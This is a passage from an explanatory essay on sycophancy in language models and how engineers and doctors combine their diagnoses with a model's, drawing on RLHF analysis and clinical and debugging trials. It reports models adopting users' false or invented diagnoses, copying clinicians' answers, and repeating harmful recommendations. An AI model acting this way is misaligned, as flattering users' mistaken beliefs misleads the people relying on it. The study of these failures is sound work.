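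Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes agreement more common. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model toward answers with high predicted rewards. In an idealised version of this training:

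new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward reward. If all answers that agree with the user's false belief earn one reward, and all answers that correct it earn another, then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Suppose a model agrees with a particular false belief 20% of the time, or odds of 1:4. If β is 2 and agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the model agrees 65% of the time. If correcting earns one point more, agreement falls to 3%. The same training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward model has learned.

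Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. They generated 64 answers of each kind for every factual question in the test. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

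People might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. They are most likely to share it when they rate answers to their own questions, as when an engineer who wrongly suspects the database gives a thumbs-up to a reply that blames it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic, but they do not test this. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes one suggestive case. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it agreed too readily, and attributed the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

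### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

The largest test of this effect in diagnosis is a medical study. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) adapted 1,391 written cases, 527 from medical exam questions and 864 from harder case reports. Nine models each read a case in the patient's own voice and ranked five diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and argued for a particular diagnosis in three further messages, without adding any symptoms.

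The researchers varied how far the patient's suspected diagnosis was from the correct one. She could believe in the correct diagnosis, a close distractor (a wrong answer that resembles the right one), an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". They also varied how she argued. One patient had read about the disease online, one feared the model's diagnosis, one had consulted other AI systems, and one claimed a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Two control patients named no disease; one asked only practical questions, and the other kept expressing vague doubt.

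The models ended 23.2% of conversations with the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis, and 32.1% when the belief was a close distractor. The 23.2% excludes beliefs about unrelated organs, because an organ is not a diagnosis. The table compares the nine-model average with the two commercial models, which were the free versions of widely used chat assistants.

| | Average of nine models | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
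|---|---|---|---|
| Practical questions: leading diagnosis changed | 16.3% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Doubt, no disease named: leading diagnosis changed | 65.0% | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| Close distractor: leading diagnosis changed | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Close distractor: patient's belief adopted | 32.1% | 10.7% | 15.7% |

Models sometimes change a diagnosis when nobody has challenged it, so the conversations with practical questions serve as a baseline. Subtracting this baseline leaves an average effect of about 37 points for a close distractor and 49 for vague doubt. The baseline varies a great deal, and the small model Mistral 7B changed its diagnosis in 59.8% of baseline conversations, so its changes under pressure are weak evidence of sycophancy.

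Manoranjan and colleagues don't report how often models reached the diagnosis the patient believed she had when she didn't mention it. Models could have reached some of the 32.1% without her suggestion, because a close distractor may already be among the diagnoses a model is considering. The invented diseases avoid this problem, since no model would reach "Avernex syndrome" by itself. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, made the invented disease its leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

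Models changed their leading diagnosis more often when patients expressed vague doubt than when they named an alternative. This may be because a doubting patient rejects the current diagnosis without offering a replacement, so the model looks for one. If an engineer asks "are you sure?" and the model changes its diagnosis, that is only weak evidence that the original was wrong, because the models often changed their answers with no new evidence. She would learn more by asking which log entry counts most strongly against the leading cause.

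Even when Claude Sonnet 5 had rated its confidence in its leading diagnosis 5 out of 5, it dropped that diagnosis in 42.0% of conversations with the doubting patient, compared with 6.6% after practical questions. It rated nearly all its leading diagnoses 4 or 5, so a high rating did little to distinguish one from another.

These changes made the models less accurate. On the exam cases, a patient who insisted on a close distractor reduced Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 60.3% to 48.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 43.4% to 31.3%. Both drops include any accuracy the models would have lost anyway through drift.

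Patients who already suspected the right diagnosis could help the model correct a wrong one. The share of conversations in which this happened ranged from 6.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. But Llama accepted close distractors almost as readily as correct beliefs, with a difference of only 4.9 points, so its high correction rate is weak evidence that it could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

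### What the simulated patient and the matching leave uncertain

Using a model as the patient let the researchers repeat the same argument thousands of times, but it makes some results hard to interpret. The patient who believed she had a rare disease was the most persuasive. The models adopted her belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with averages of 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patients. But she also said that she had been ill for a long time and had seen many doctors. A real doctor could reasonably treat that as part of her history and give more weight to uncommon diseases. Manoranjan and colleagues count every move toward her belief as sycophancy, so they probably overstate it in her case.

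The scripts also fit some cases badly, because the patient who feared the model's diagnosis argued against it even when she believed it herself. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 5 kept a correct diagnosis less often when the patient named that diagnosis (75.0%) than when she named a close distractor (79.4%). Real patients would rarely argue this way, so the study probably understates how safely a model handles a user who is right.

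The researchers turned off the models' optional reasoning modes, and the patients described their illnesses in more clinical detail than most people could. The commercial models might therefore do better or worse in ordinary use.

Deciding whether two diagnoses are the same is another source of error, because one disease can have different names ("heart attack" and "myocardial infarction") and different diseases can have similar ones ("carpal tunnel syndrome" and "cubital tunnel syndrome"). To check for adoption, the researchers used a program that measures how far apart two medical terms are in meaning, and treated any pair closer than 0.15 as the same disease. They chose that cutoff using 17 pairs they assembled by hand. It wrongly merges the two tunnel syndromes, which are 0.115 apart, and wrongly separates "acute kidney injury" from the same injury with its cause named, which are 0.203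 apart. To check whether a diagnosis had changed, they first looked up both names in a standard medical vocabulary and used the distance only if the lookup failed.

These errors seem to matter little for the main result. Manoranjan and colleagues removed the 104 cases in which their method had treated the close distractor as the correct answer. How often each model changed its answer when given a close distractor, and how often it adopted the distractor, shifted by at most 0.7 points. The errors matter more for accuracy on the harder case reports, where six of the nine models did not lose accuracy when given a close distractor, probably because the scoring accepted some distractors as correct.

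The matching also counts different kinds of answers as adoption. In one conversation, Gemma 3 correctly diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, in a man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years. After one message from the frightened patient, its leading diagnosis became "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)", which attaches an invented name to a real lung disease other than silicosis. The study counts this as adopting the invented disease, and a patient who read the answer would see that disease at the top of the list. Excluding names with such additions would lower Gemma's adoption rate for invented diseases by 17.8 points on the exam cases.

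### Beginners debugging with an agreeable assistant

To study the effect on people, Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to debug two small programs that train prediction models. Each program contained four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to support the student's beliefs.

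Success was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of target cases a prediction model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On a scale where 0% is the broken program and 100% is the fully repaired one, students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% gain was not significantly better than no improvement.

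Students asked questions containing misconceptions at similar rates with both chatbots and followed the advice about equally often, but the advice differed. Over-reliance, such as putting conceptually wrong code into the program after the chatbot had endorsed it, made up 47.4% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one. The less sycophantic chatbot also corrected some of the students' false beliefs about the program, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect on their beliefs.

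Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another rejected accurate advice about overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training data) and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward it for agreeing with users.

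The size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because both chatbots were unusual. A separate model that had been given the planted errors identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The less sycophantic one could therefore correct mistakes that an ordinary assistant might miss, while the other had instructions to agree. The students were also beginners with little time. An experienced engineer would probably recognise more of the bad advice, at least in systems she knows well.

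In the pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because the questions contained too little about what the students believed. Bo and colleagues therefore had the students write down theories and encouraged them to ask about those. An engineer can do the opposite and ask what could explain the symptoms before she mentions that she suspects the database.

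### Separating observations from the suspected cause

That advice comes too late if the ticket already contains a suspected cause. Seegers and colleagues designed their system for the mining trucks to address this problem. It first rewrites each ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms and stores any suspected cause separately. Several agents then investigate using the neutral description and shared evidence. Only a separate agent receives the suspected cause, and it must look for evidence both for and against that cause. The system then ranks this agent's conclusion alongside the other agents' hypotheses, without giving it special status.

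The researchers compared this system with a single agent that read the whole ticket. Both used Claude Sonnet 5 and the same tools on the twelve incidents. The table shows how often the top three hypotheses pointed to code the engineers later changed to fix the fault.

| | Separate agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module (a large part of the program) | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
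| Right function (a small part of a file) | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A lead of two incidents could easily be chance, and isolating the suspected cause can't explain all of it. The more expensive system also used several methods of analysis and ranked a hypothesis higher when different agents reached it independently. Only six of the twelve tickets contained a suspected cause, so isolating it could have helped in at most half of them. A fair test would run the same group of agents twice, once with the suspected cause isolated and once with it visible to all of them.

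The individual incidents are more informative. In one, a truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The neutral description kept the observation but left out the theory. One agent then found that above a certain speed the software stopped searching for ground the truck couldn't drive on, so it had missed the edge when the truck briefly went too fast. The single agent didn't find this, although it had access to the same recordings.

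Even then, the system ranked the right explanation third, because only one agent had found it. Rewarding agreement protects against one agent's odd idea, but it also penalises a correct idea that is hard to find.

In another incident, a truck finished unloading after a restart even though its trailer was still tilted too far. The agent checking the reporter's theory rejected it and found the real defect, a safety check that briefly reported a safe angle after each restart. Three agents that hadn't seen the theory found the same defect. The single agent wasn't misled here either. It first suspected the right function, though it missed the role of the restart.

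An engineer can copy the method by splitting a ticket into two parts and using two separate sessions. In the shop's case, "some payment requests have timed out since 13:40" is an observation, while "the payment provider is down again" is a theory worded as a fact. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that their system could let such a theory through. The engineer should also avoid removing too much, since the agent could not have found the hidden ramp edge without the brief excess of speed.

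### What a hunch is worth

Withholding the reporter's suspicion altogether would have had a drawback. In one of the truck incidents, only the agent that received it produced a hypothesis that both engineers rated fully correct. A suspicion may be the only record in the ticket of something an experienced operator noticed.

Bayes' rule can determine how much weight to give a user's hunch. Suppose the shop's engineer has suspected the payment provider in 60% of the incidents it caused and in 20% of those it didn't. Her suspicion then has a likelihood ratio of 3. On the original list, it raises the provider from 15% to 35% and lowers the connection theory from 50% to 38%. Her suspicion is useful evidence, but a model should not rank the provider first on that basis alone. If she blamed the provider equally often whatever the cause, her suspicion should not change the probabilities.

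The calculation also assumes that her hunch rests on information the model doesn't have. If she suspects the provider because of timeouts in the logs, and the model has read the same logs, adding her suspicion counts the timeouts twice. It is best for her to give the model the reason for her hunch. For example, if she says that the provider caused the last two outages at this hour, the model can check and weigh that observation. If she can't name a reason, she can still list the provider as one hypothesis among others, as Marozzo and Liò's agent does with an owner's guess.

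### When each takes the other's echo for support

The danger is greatest when the engineer treats the model's answer as independent of her own. One student in Bo and colleagues' study asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken theory. The chatbot went along with the theory and produced code that had nothing to do with the real errors. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. Afterwards the student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

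The same thing could happen in the shop. The engineer mentions her hunch, and the model correctly raises the probability that the payment provider is the cause from 15% to 35%. She sees the provider move up the list, treats this as new evidence as strong as her original hunch, and raises her own estimate to 61%. She then tells the model that she is now fairly sure. If the model gives that statement the same weight as the hunch, the probability reaches 83%, although nobody has looked at any payment records.

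The user's guess can also influence the diagnosis after the conversation in which the model repeated it. If the user writes "suspected cause: payment provider" in the ticket, a colleague's model may later treat this as an experienced engineer's judgement, and the colleague may take the model's agreement as a second opinion. If the ticket records who first suggested the cause, and on what evidence, the next reader can see that all the support comes from one hunch.

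## Who states a diagnosis first, and what agreement is worth

By the time a ticket records who first suggested a cause, the engineer and the model may already have influenced each other. She can limit that influence through the order in which the two of them state their diagnoses. The main arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Judgement it protects | Main risk | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
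| Model first | The model's | The person anchors on its answer | Low, since she starts from a draft |
| Person first, and the model reads her answer | The person's first answer | The model repeats it | A full diagnosis alone, then a review |
| Both at once, with the model's answer beside the case | The model's | Nobody knows what she would have thought alone | Low |
| Both blind, then a comparison | Both first answers | She gives way too easily in the comparison | A full diagnosis alone, then a comparison |

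The question of who should state a diagnosis first predates language models. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI program's findings immediately with showing them only after the radiologists had made a provisional decision.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a language model. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, each worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long prompt. For each case, the model listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also combine its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table that showed who had proposed each one and included a critique of each.

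In one group, 27 doctors read the model's analysis before writing their own. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote their answers using ordinary sources such as Google, pasted them into the model along with the case, and then revised them. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored it out of 19 points for its list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

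| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's answer | 75% |
| Doctors with the model second | 82% |
| Doctors with the model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives the model's own score as 87% in its results and 90% in its abstract. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the abstract may have rounded the median while the results report the mean. Both figures come from only 30 answers, five for each case.

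The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the interval almost reaches zero.

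Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's answer is more persuasive when it comes first. That would explain the result, because the model scored higher than the doctors did alone, so doctors who relied on it more would have gained more. With a less accurate model, showing its answer first could do harm, as the planted errors did in the Lahore trial.

Doctors who saw the model second also benefited. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and nearly all of the drops were a single point. A third of the doctors gave the model only the required material, yet all of these changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

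Writing an answer first took doctors little extra time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors answered first and 631 when the model did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which is less likely to be due to chance. An engineer in the middle of an outage might still not want to take that extra time.

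### Why first answers are a weak baseline

The 75% is the average of the first answers from the group that saw the model second, not the score of a separate group working without AI. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes anything those doctors would have gained by looking at the case again. They also knew that the model's help was coming, and may have put less effort into their first answers. This possible drop in effort also affects the comparison between 75% and the model-first group's 85%, even though doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups.

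A kidney medicine trial shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) assigned 44 clinicians to work without AI. Another 53 wrote their diagnoses before seeing a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise them.

| | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
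|---|---|
| Separate group without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, first answers | 25.4% |
| AI group, after GPT-5's suggestion | 57.5% |

The gain is 32 points over the AI group's own first answers, but 20 points over the separate group. The clinicians who expected a suggestion may have tried less hard at first, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues that used the same cases, doctors without AI had a median score of 74%, which gives some support to Everett and colleagues' baseline. The gain in the newer trial is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

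### When the model has already read the answer

Everett and colleagues' prompt told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in the second-opinion group, the doctor pasted in the case and the answers together, so the model had both from the start. The researchers compared 29 doctors' first answers with the model's output for the same cases, with and without those answers in its input.

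| | Model had read the doctor's answers | Model had not |
|---|---|---|
| All the doctor's diagnoses on the model's list | 48% | 3% |
| All the doctor's next steps on the model's list | 52% | 24% |

This check used only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses, 14 of 29 against 1 of 29, is too large to dismiss. The gap also undermines the combined table, which could count a diagnosis as made by both doctor and model when the model had only repeated the doctor's.

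Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on a larger scale, with 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases and 21 configurations of eight models. They too told the models to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which the models listed at least three of an expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after they read the expert's reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the doctors' answers from Everett and colleagues' trial, the corresponding share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

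Some of this influence is useful. Reading an expert's list made the models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis. But the correct diagnosis was always on the expert's list, so Lopez and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning rather than copying.

They also gave the models a list that lacked the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, barely fell. The misleading reasoning also included some harmful recommendations for next steps. Doctors had rated some of these as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those at least once in its 20 runs.

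A clinician's misleading reasoning does less harm to a model's diagnosis when the clinician admits doubt. In tests with three models, researchers added a statement to the clinician's reasoning that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs alone and 65.1% after misleading reasoning, and adding the statement eliminated this drop.

### Reading the model's answer afterwards or alongside the case

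*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two other arrangements on 82 difficult hormone and gland cases. It tested PULSE, a system that combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. In serial collaboration, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's answer and revised their own. PULSE's answer was also based only on the case, so this is close to the blind arrangement. In concurrent collaboration, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's answer beside the case from the start.

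PULSE's first diagnosis was correct in 47 of the 82 cases. The ranges in the table run from the lowest doctor's figure to the highest, and the last two rows give the paper's percentages as numbers of cases.

| | Serial | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE's correctness | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Doctor wrong, among PULSE's 47 correct cases | 4–10 | 6–20 |
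| Doctor right, among PULSE's 35 wrong cases | 0–3 | 3–14 |

Doctors who had already committed to a diagnosis followed PULSE much more closely in their final answers than the concurrent group did, even though one might expect them to stay more independent. When PULSE was wrong, the doctors who had committed first were almost always wrong too. Some of these cases were probably hard, though one doctor in the concurrent group got 14 of them right.

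Moving toward PULSE's answer was often sensible, since PULSE was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors in the concurrent group used it as one more source of information and kept their own judgement. They may be right, but the two groups had different doctors, only five or six in each, and half of the concurrent group were less experienced. The serial group also considered every case twice. The difference between the groups may therefore have little to do with when the doctors saw PULSE's answer.

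In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, which used fixed suggestions from GPT-5, clinicians who answered before seeing the suggestion were harder to mislead. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, and only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to be all the answers that were correct at first, including many for which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. If so, the risk from a wrong suggestion is higher than one in 69.

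If the engineer writes down her diagnosis before seeing the model's, her first answer is reliably preserved, but her final answer may not be independent. To find out whether she and the model reached the same cause separately, she should compare their first answers.

### A mathematical model of the order

Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, worked out mathematically when each order is better. In their gatekeeper pathway, an AI program screens every patient, and a specialist sees only those it flags. In the second-opinion pathway, the specialist examines the patient first and then consults the program. If the two diagnoses conflict, the specialist adopts the second one with this probability:

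probability of adopting the second diagnosis = min(1, strength of the second / strength of the first)

The strength of a diagnosis is the probability that it is true before anyone examines the patient, multiplied by the chance that the other party would then make the opposite mistake. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease, the program wrongly flags 38% of healthy patients, and the specialist misses 23% of sick ones. If the program says a patient is sick and the specialist says she is healthy, the strengths are:

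- **healthy**: 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.304
- **sick**: 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046

If the program gives its diagnosis first, the specialist always keeps her own, stronger diagnosis. If she goes first, she switches to the program's weaker diagnosis with probability 0.046 / 0.304, or 15%. The same two opinions can therefore lead to different decisions depending on who goes first, which would not happen under Bayes' rule.

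Dai and Singh describe this as anchoring, because the specialist sometimes keeps the first diagnosis despite a conflicting second one. But compared with a specialist who always chooses the stronger diagnosis, their specialist gives too much weight to the second. Their results depend on how their specialist chooses, and real doctors may choose differently.

In one of their examples, the program detects 97% of sick patients, and the specialist wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy ones. The other error rates are those above. A missed disease costs 150 units and an unnecessary treatment 50. Their formulas then give these average costs per patient:

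| Probability of disease | Specialist alone | Program as gatekeeper | Program as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.9 | **8.4** | 9.5 |
| 33% | **13.1** | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 18.5 | 19.5 | **14.8** |

The gatekeeper is best for low-risk patients because it prevents unnecessary treatment, and the second opinion is best for high-risk patients because it catches diseases the specialist missed. The specialist does best alone for patients in between, which Dai and Singh emphasise because these patients' diagnoses are among the most uncertain. In this example, though, that group covers only risks from 31% to 35%, and at 33% using the program as a gatekeeper would raise costs by less than 1%.

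The gatekeeper pathway also differs from Everett and colleagues' model-first group, in which a doctor considered every case. The closest counterpart to the gatekeeper pathway in software is a program that decides which alerts should wake an engineer. The calculations assume that the program and the specialist judge independently, which would not be true if a language model read the specialist's diagnosis first.

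### What agreement is worth

Suppose a fault has only two possible causes. The engineer picks the right one 70% of the time and the model 80% of the time. If they judge independently, they can agree in two ways:

- **both right**: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- **both wrong**: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

With only two possible causes, two wrong answers must be the same. Both answers are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so they agree in 62%. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%.

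Now suppose the model copies the engineer in a random half of cases. In those cases they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. In the other half, the model judges independently, as before.

- **agree and right**: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.63
- **agree and wrong**: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.18

They now agree in 81% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 78% of the time (0.63 / 0.81). This is slightly lower than the 80% for the model's independent answer alone. The share of cases in which both are wrong, and she sees no disagreement that could alert her to the error, has tripled from 6% to 18%.

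Bayes' rule gives the same results. The odds that the engineer's answer is right are 7:3. An independent model agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that copies her half the time agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, so the ratio drops to 1.5.

An older model could plausibly copy the doctor's diagnoses in half of cases. In Everett and colleagues' check, complete overlap between the model's list and the doctor's rose from 3% to 48% when the model had read the doctor's diagnoses. If the model either copied the whole list or ignored it, it copied in about 46% of cases. This estimate is rough because the model could also have added one or two of the doctor's diagnoses to its own list, and because two lists with the same diagnoses can rank different ones first.

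Even without copying, the engineer and the model may both find the same cases hard. Suppose half of the faults are easy, and on these the engineer is right 90% of the time and the model is always right. On the hard half, the engineer is right 50% of the time and the model 60%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%, but when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time, and only 60% on the hard faults. Accuracy when they agree could fall further if both rely on the same misleading evidence, such as a log with a wrong timestamp.

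Having more possible causes, by contrast, makes agreement stronger evidence. If there were four equally tempting wrong causes, two independent mistakes would match a quarter of the time, and a shared diagnosis would be right about 97% of the time. A match on an unusual and specific cause is therefore stronger evidence than a match on "something in the database", provided neither party got the idea from the other.

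### What to do when they disagree

In the example with two causes, only the engineer is right in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2) and only the model is right in 24% (0.3 × 0.8), so the model is right in 63% of their disagreements. Copying halves the number of disagreements but doesn't change this percentage, because the model can disagree only when it hasn't copied. If she had to choose at once, she should follow the model, though she would be wrong more than a third of the time.

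Arguing with the model may not establish which diagnosis is correct. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

| | Gave way to the correct diagnosis | Gave way to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 6% |

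The engineer learns almost nothing when GPT-4o gives way. If GPT-5 gave way at the rates in the last row, the likelihood ratio would be about 4, and the probability that she is right would rise from 37% to 71% when it did. But GPT-5 kept a wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, so when it doesn't give way, that is much weaker evidence that she is wrong.

A better approach is to find an observation on which the two explanations differ. Suppose her diagnosis is the slow query and the model's is exhausted database connections. The single-server rollback would help distinguish them, because errors on that server should have a 0.9 probability of falling if the model's diagnosis is right and a 0.1 probability if hers is.

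If errors decrease only on that server, the probability that the model is right rises from 63% to 94%. If errors there don't decrease, it drops to 16%, and the engineer's explanation becomes the more likely one. If errors decrease on every server at once, neither explanation accounts for it, and she should look for another cause.

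## Whether a person and a model together diagnose better than either alone

One way an engineer and a model can do better together than either would alone is to settle a disagreement with a test, such as the single-server rollback. Whether people and models do better together in practice depends partly on the standard of comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge. But if accuracy is all that matters and there is no synergy, it would be better to use whichever is more accurate alone.

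### What synergy requires

In the earlier example of a fault with two possible causes, the engineer is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and they judge independently. The table shows how 100 such incidents would turn out under each of four ways the engineer could handle disagreements.

| Who was right at first | Incidents | Always follows the model | Picks at random | Picks with some skill | Always picks correctly |
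|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the engineer | 14 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Only the model | 24 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct final diagnoses** | **100** | **80** | **75** | **84** | **94** |

If she picks at random, the pair is right 75 times. This is augmentation, because she would have been right 70 times alone, but the model alone would have been right 80 times.

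An engineer and a model can diagnose better together than either alone only if each solves some incidents that the other misses. Suppose that, out of 100 incidents, the engineer solves 70 and the model solves the same 70 plus 10 more. Choosing between their answers could then produce at most 80 correct diagnoses, which is the model's score alone.

Something must also tell her whom to follow in each case. When the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats it only if:

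her own right answers that she keeps > the model's right answers that she rejects

The engineer who picks at random keeps 7 and rejects 12, so she does worse than the model. The engineer with some skill keeps 10 and rejects 6. Her skill might come from running a test or from knowing that the model has no access to part of the system. Conversation may also produce synergy by turning up a cause that neither had come up with, but the table leaves this out.

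### Trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that is now mainly of historical interest. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, and the rest had only their usual sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

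That last figure comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. The comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own questions without training. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help physicians.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial in Pakistan, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All 58 physicians who completed it had been trained to use language models. Those with access to one scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, which is strong evidence of augmentation. Because both groups had the training, the trial measured the effect of access to a model and can't show what the training added, though the paper presents the result as support for AI education. The unaided physicians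 scored far lower than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, which left more room for a model to help. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, found no gain in accuracy. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

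| Trial | Person alone | Person with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan (score) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Prof. Valmed (leading diagnosis correct) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The physicians with Prof. Valmed worked faster, averaging 94 seconds per case against 206. If accuracy really is the same, that is a useful gain. But the tool raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Before consulting it, they were 39% confident on average and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24.

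The separate unaided group achieved 35%, so the rise from 22% to 33% does not show augmentation. As in the kidney trial, people's first answers are a poor baseline when they expect help. The trial also used only three cases, all taken from published reports, so it provides little evidence of how Prof. Valmed would do on other diseases.

None of these trials found synergy, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also scored below the model. Individual doctors sometimes beat the model. In Huang and colleagues' study of hormone and gland cases, the best of the six doctors who saw PULSE's answer alongside each case beat PULSE by only four cases out of 82.

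### Knowing whom to follow

The same pattern appears beyond medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them before language models were in wide use. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23).

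When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
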